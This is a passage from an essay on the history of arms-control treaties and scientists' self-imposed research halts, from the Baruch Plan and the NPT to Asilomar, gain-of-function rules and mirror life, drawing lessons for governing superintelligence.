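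Baruch's process would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would therefore have revealed its secrets at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs at the end and could have withdrawn before then. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

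Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. The United States would have disarmed first, with little way of knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

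Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949. Even if both governments had meant well, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. The Soviets had reason to fear this. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept Baruch's plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

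A more tactful plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances, such as rough military parity between the two countries, could have led to an agreement. Instead, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, found that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One lesson of the plan is that if the leading country waits until last to give up its lead, its rivals will suspect that it never means to.

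### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1968 governments settled for a more modest agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans the spread of nuclear weapons but not the weapons themselves. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. Hatz reports one argument that such a deal became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and had a shared interest in preventing other countries from getting the bomb.

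The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people want to copy for AI, checks compliance through a system called safeguards. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count, seal and film it. The inspectors aim to notice in time if a country diverts enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is feasible because bomb material is scarce, radioactive and hard to make.

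Safeguards work less well against material that a country never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site that the agency visited regularly. In response, the agency's members drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it is optional for countries.

Inspectors caught North Korea cheating in 1992, when their samples showed that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Over the next decade other governments tried threats, aid and negotiation, but North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Libya, which had also cheated, gave up its programme in 2003 after a shipment of its centrifuge parts was intercepted. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it when they built their bombs.

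In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts only ten countries that have ever built them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. According to Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog, countries started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If ten of those led to a bomb, between two-thirds and three-quarters did not.

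These are probably the most encouraging numbers in the history of arms control, but they make the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was. Kennedy was describing what might happen if talks on banning nuclear tests failed, and he had a reason to make it sound alarming. Considering a programme is also a long way from building a bomb. Some countries had other reasons to stop. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when it learned that they were working on weapons. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s, partly because its officers came to prefer spending the money on conventional arms. Countries that had already lost interest in the bomb found it easy to sign the treaty.

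The treaty probably made those decisions last. A government that had given up the bomb could be fairly confident that its neighbours had too. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious nuclear programmes, went further in 1991 and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities.

Iran is now the hardest case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. According to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, the UN nuclear agency's inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the first attack. They cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. By the agency's usual yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors cancelled a visit to a newly declared enrichment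 plant at Isfahan, planned for the day the first attack began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Iran had enriched its uranium far beyond the 4.5 per cent that its power reactor uses, so its neighbours had good reason to worry. But the attacks gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out, since anything they found might become a target. The same conflict between inspection and security helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that in November members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty, which any member state can do with three months' notice.

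The treaty's last three regular review conferences also failed to agree on a final document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the latest failed because the United States insisted on criticising Iran and Iran refused to accept the criticism. In 2022, Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The failures don't change any country's legal obligations, but they suggest that members would find it very hard to agree on a stronger treaty.

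### Caps on the two largest arsenals

The NPT set no limits on the American and Soviet arsenals, so the two governments negotiated their own, beginning in 1972. Under the most thorough of these agreements, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they eliminated a category of land-based missiles, destroying almost 2,700 of them under inspection. The United States left that treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000, although much of the decline is due to the end of the Cold War.

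The last agreement, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) traces the treaty's decline. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

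Putin had offered to keep to the caps for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer. He called New START a bad deal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), and wanted a new treaty that included China. China refuses to join one. It has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, so equal limits would not constrain it today, but limits based on current numbers would keep it in third place. Russia says any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

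The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks quickly (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Nearly eight months later, its spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Xi did leave out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may mean that China has become more flexible. But the leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'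 from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

For three years after inspections and data exchanges ended, both sides said they were keeping to New START's caps. That suggests the caps had not been preventing a large build-up that either side badly wanted. Losing the inspections and data exchanges may matter more than losing the caps, because a government that cannot see what its rival is building tends to plan for the worst.

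### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment to deliver them as weapons. The rule depends on purpose because the same organisms have legitimate uses, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine.

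The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this because it had already decided in 1969 to give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. President Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

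The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, said that it employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000. By his account, one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Historians treat some of Alibek's claims with caution, but American officials who later helped to dismantle the plant found fermenters that each held 20,000 litres.

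In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a violation but had no right to investigate, and some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was able to map where the victims had been only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

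By then, people who had worked in the programme had exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A founding member of the convention had violated it on an industrial scale for its first 17 years in force. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

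The lack of inspections also hurt honest members, because they could not prove they were complying. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same. In the 1990s governments negotiated over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Both concerns were serious, since a factory can use the same fermenter for vaccines and weapons, and can clean it before inspectors arrive.

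The convention had some success. No government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons, and most members have probably never tried to make any. But it worked mainly for countries that didn't want the weapons. It barely slowed the country that wanted them most.

### A chemical ban with inspectors

Governments promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but that treaty let them keep stockpiles. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids members to make, keep or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have.

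The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, employs inspectors who watch the destruction of chemical weapons and routinely visit commercial chemical plants. A member may also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none has ever done so. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stock, more than a decade late, and the inspectors confirmed that all the declared agents were gone. A handful of countries, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea, remain outside the convention.

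"Declared" is an important qualification. Russia finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons in 2017. In March 2018, Russian agents tried to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret.

Syria was the convention's hardest test. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb the government's forces. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries destroyed. Inspectors removed most of the arsenal during a civil war, but Syria had not declared all of it. Its air force used sarin again in 2017, killing about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. It also repeatedly dropped cylinders of chlorine,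 which no treaty can abolish because cities need it to treat drinking water.

As in North Korea, detecting Syria's violations was much easier than stopping them. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end their joint investigation. The United States launched air strikes in 2017 and again in 2018 with Britain and France, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote. The inspectors gained real access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

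### Before a weapon spreads, and after a threat returns

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese state company had already offered a portable version for sale that year, and the US Army was preparing to buy a similar device until the Pentagon cancelled the purchase in October. As far as outsiders know, no army has made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal since.

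The ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, so it must have succeeded for other reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for it, and the injury is horrifying and easy to imagine. The ban is also narrow, so governments gave up very little. Armies may still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distances, destroy sensors and dazzle people temporarily, and a laser that blinds someone by accident is legal. The timing also helped, because no army had yet trained with the weapon or come to rely on it.

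Anti-personnel landmines are a harder test of a treaty because armies had used them for generations. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning them, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but no member left for a quarter of a century.

Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five countries bordering Russia to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Their governments argued that mines would slow an invading army and that Russia had never accepted the same limits. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines under the treaty. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty prevents a country at war from withdrawing until the war is over. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide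 for.

All five countries that left gave the required six months' notice, which is far better than what the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. But a ban that members can leave when they feel threatened may fail in the situations it was made for. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat from Russia does not by itself explain who left.

### Did norms or weak weapons do the work?

Scholars disagree about why governments accept such bans. Some, including Richard Price in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) and Nina Tannenwald in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), stress norms. They argue that governments came to see certain weapons as illegitimate and that this belief restrained them even when the weapons might have helped. Sceptics think governments give up only weapons they don't need.

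The sceptics have a good deal of evidence. Poison gas depends on the wind, and soldiers with masks can fight through it. Germs take days to make people ill and can spread to the attacker's own side. A country with nuclear weapons has little need for either. The recognised nuclear powers promised more than half a century ago to negotiate away their nuclear weapons, which they value most, and they still have them.

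As with other abandoned technologies, the test is what people at the time thought the weapons were worth. Soviet leaders would hardly have employed tens of thousands of people to make biological weapons if they had considered them useless. The United States had similar science and was part of the same rivalry, yet it had come to the opposite view, which suggests that military value was partly a matter of judgement.

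In a 2019 study, Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war in Syria and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. They concluded that the attacks were part of a strategy to drive civilians out of rebel areas. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sinks into the basements where people hide from shelling. Gas is evidently useful to a government that is fighting people without masks. Many governments have fought such wars since 1945, and very few have used it. Military value alone does not easily explain their restraint, though some may have feared foreign intervention more than they cared about the norm.

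Tannenwald points out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, and she finds that some officials worried about public revulsion. But their military advisers also doubted that there were suitable targets, and an attack might have drawn in the Soviet Union. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate the two explanations in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), a survey experiment that asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. The public does not decide on nuclear strikes, but the result suggests that the taboo is weaker than it looks when the weapon offers a clear advantage.

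Norms seem to matter most where a weapon's value is moderate or disputed. They can also reduce that value over time, because armies that don't expect to use a weapon stop training with it and stop designing better versions. But norms may not survive a sharp rise in a weapon's value, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty show. None of these treaties persuaded a major power to give up a weapon it considered essential to its survival.

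### What inspectors can see

A ban on a weapon worth having depends much more on checking that countries comply. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so governments must find a way to limit the weapon without giving up the civilian uses. They argue that the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and on how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. If it is widely used, inspectors then see a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty.

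Deployed long-range missiles are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, have few civilian counterparts, and sit at launch sites that the other side can watch by satellite. Enriched uranium has civilian uses, but few enough that inspectors can follow it from plant to plant. Chemical weapons are harder. Inspectors can measure a declared stockpile and watch it being destroyed, but they cannot follow every industrial chemical. Biological weapons are the hardest of these to monitor, since the equipment is ordinary and a small sample can grow into a large stock.

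The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed transferring all dangerous nuclear work from national governments to an international body, so that inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's purpose. No later arms treaty has gone that far. The plan would have required governments that barely trusted each other to trust an international body with something they considered vital to their security.

Timing also made a large difference, although acting early was not enough. In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and this imbalance was a large part of what prevented a ban. The United States did not want to give up its lead, and the Soviet Union did not want to accept being behind. By the time of the NPT, five countries had the bomb, and the treaty did not require them to disarm quickly. It still came early for most of its members, which had not yet built a weapon and so had no arsenal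 to surrender and no generals who depended on one. Only South Africa has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

Inspections give governments time to act, but even good ones cannot guarantee success. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon fourteen years after inspectors discovered that it had made a false declaration. Other governments failed to use that time, partly because North Korea could have responded to an attack by shelling Seoul, the South Korean capital. The world has been able to live with North Korea's few bombs because, though dangerous, they did not give the country power over everyone else.

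## Can scientists halt their own research?

Most arms treaties came after somebody had built the weapon. A few scientists have tried to act earlier, while the danger was still an experiment or an idea. The first serious attempt concerned the atomic bomb.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. He had realised that if a neutron striking an atom released two more, and each of those struck another atom, the reaction could multiply until it exploded. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on letters and interviews, Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists share their results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his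 chain reaction would not work, and found secrecy in science alien.

News of the Berlin discovery reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who now lived there, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, and Szilard by assuming that one would work.

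Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. By the middle of March the Columbia physicists estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. That week German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed to delay the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends telegraphed a plan to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who came first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. British physicists, a group in Washington and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr agreed to the plan.

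Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. (Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy.) If others published first, his group might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some of them alerted the British and German governments.

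Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it did. In June two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection either, published the first step of that route. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, set up a committee that vetted fission papers for the journals. Authors would not lose credit, because their papers would eventually be published with the original dates. Within weeks Breit had stopped all sensitive American publication on fission without government help.

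Weart thought one of the withheld results might have changed the course of the war. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, while German physicists wrongly concluded that it would not work. A team led by Patrick Park at Princeton questioned this story in *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations* (2025). EPJ's summary of the paper points to a shortage of high-purity graphite, the form of carbon a reactor needs. If that was the real obstacle, Fermi's result would have helped the Germans less than Weart supposed. In a case study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace similarly judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons.

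Szilard wanted to keep the results from Hitler, not to stop the experiments. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible. Withholding results also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a Soviet bomb.

### The recombinant DNA pause

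In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA into live *E. coli*, but gave this up after another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns. At a meeting the next year, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there were excited and alarmed, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The academy put Berg in charge.

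In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until a conference could assess them. Compliance was voluntary, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone apparently complied. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required stronger physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, and biological containment, meaning host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made guidelines based on these recommendations a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

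The feared organisms never appeared. Biologists learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated, and by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on the research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards.

Admirers regard this as a model of responsible restraint. An account carried by the Center for Genetics and Society calls the moratorium "unprecedented, but it worked". The scientists who stood to gain most raised the alarm themselves and accepted rules that could change with the evidence.

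The historian Sheldon Krimsky thought the Asilomar meeting was far too narrow, because it concentrated on experiments the participants wanted to do and neglected commercial uses. The organisers had deliberately excluded biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people. Many scientists hoped to keep the government from regulating them. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), written by a participant, reports that only four of those attending were non-scientists. The writer was one of the four, whose job was to warn the others how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

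In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists. After several months the board recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards. The scientists' fear that outsiders would shut down the field looks exaggerated, at least in that city.

Asilomar offers less guidance on risks to humanity's survival. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would remove half the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by roughly a month. She could not tell whether the scientists would have stopped indefinitely if the danger had looked that bad. They wanted to get on with their experiments, and many thought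 it wrong in principle to constrain science.

### Cloned and edited babies

The genetic questions that Asilomar had left out came up again in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Within days President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off too. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, partly because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human.

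Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Anyone who tried to clone a person would have to expect many failed pregnancies and perhaps sick children. Most people find human cloning repellent, and few would-be parents need it, so scientists had little reason to break the taboo.

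Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo, egg or sperm that descendants can inherit, has more obvious medical uses. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA, made it a realistic prospect after 2012. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social consensus. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same two conditions.

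He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The medical case was poor, since clinics can already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child at conception. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some objected privately, but none spoke out publicly. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He Jiankui had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

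The norm held after He's experiment. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and none explicitly allowed them. The United States restricts such pregnancies indirectly. Since 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to forbid the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials involving them, and no trial can lawfully start without the agency's permission.

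Scientists still disagreed about a formal moratorium. In March 2019 Berg joined 17 others, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, in proposing one in *Nature*. It would have lasted a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, thought a moratorium would be too rigid. In May 2025 three associations of gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year halt.

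That year, however, a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, with backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company said it would not attempt a pregnancy until it had shown that editing was safe. Preventive and another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, both wanted to prevent inherited disease. But most couples at risk can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one, so the medical market for editing may be small. The market for enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer, would be much larger, and enhancement is also the use that alarms people most.

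### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. The controversial ones make a pathogen more dangerous, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year.

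The American government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible through the air. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, once they had a system for reviewing such projects one by one. They had not shown that the experiments were safe, and the new system reviewed only a few projects in its first years.

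After Covid-19 emerged, the definition became a political issue. NIH had funded work in Wuhan in which researchers combined parts of bat coronaviruses, and some of the resulting viruses made mice sicker than the original virus did. NIH maintained that its rules did not cover the work because nobody had shown that those bat viruses infected people. Critics thought the rules should have covered this kind of research.

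In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a stricter policy. NIH suspended 40 projects that July. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list because it included bacterial and fungal work that posed little risk to the public.

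The United States Government (2026) policy issued on 20 July bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but this policy can apply to any pathogen. Research that merely "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes is still eligible for funding if an independent panel finds that the prohibition does not cover it.

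The wording is broad enough to cause problems for ordinary science. Virologists often adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines, which changes the host range. Whether such a project is forbidden depends on how likely and how serious someone judges the harm to be. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy would impede the response to outbreaks. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the grey area because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do.

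A short list misses new dangers, while a broad description catches harmless work and leaves scientists guessing what is forbidden. If they guess wrong, their institution can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years. Yet a company that takes no federal money can still do the forbidden experiments. According to the policy, stopping all such work would require new legislation.

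### Mirror life

The closest scientific precedent for a ban on superintelligence concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

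Such a bacterium might be very hard to stop. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. It would have less food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without control. They also published a 299-page technical report, and proposed that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

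The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that several of the 38 scientists had hoped to make a mirror organism but changed their minds after studying the risks. The group estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

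About a hundred people signed a similar appeal in February 2025 at a meeting marking 50 years since Asilomar, and scientists met again in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. In March 2026, BBC Science Focus reported, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. Another international conference followed in Singapore that September.

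The only firm rule so far is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which classifies the "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. As of September, no government had passed a law banning it, according to Huxiu.

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. One immunologist told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the technical report had neglected how the immune system might respond and which existing drugs might work. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers thought the reversed structure that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells. *Mirror Life*, an essay on the blog archive Rogue Scholar, argues that scientists have repeatedly called for halts to new biology, from recombinant DNA to synthetic cells, and that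 the work brought benefits without the feared disasters.

That record is a reason to discount frightening scenarios somewhat, but it is little evidence of how an immune system would handle a mirror bacterium. The case for a halt also depends on what benefits we would give up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that mirror bacteria, unlike nuclear weapons, seem to offer no substantial benefits. If so, forgoing them is worthwhile even if the catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

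It is harder to decide how early to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would let laboratories produce mirror drugs in quantity, but it would also be one of the largest steps towards a mirror cell. A rule that covers only the finished organism may come too late, while stopping earlier would mean giving up real medical benefits. ControlAI's draft bill raises the same problem with its "precursors" to superintelligence.

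### When scientists stop

The six cases differ in who could do the work and in what they stood to gain.

| Research | Who could do it at the time | Money at stake | Public revulsion | Condition for ending the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | A few leading laboratories | Hopes of nuclear power | None; few people knew | No further danger from publishing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A growing number of laboratories | Little yet, but great promise | Some, mostly later | A conference |
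| Human cloning | A few specialised teams | Very little | Very strong | None in most laws |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Small but growing | Strong, weaker for preventing disease | Safety and social consensus |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Specialised virology laboratories | Mostly research grants | Limited before Covid-19 | A new review system |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Little, apart from mirror molecules | Little; few people know of it | Compelling evidence of safety |

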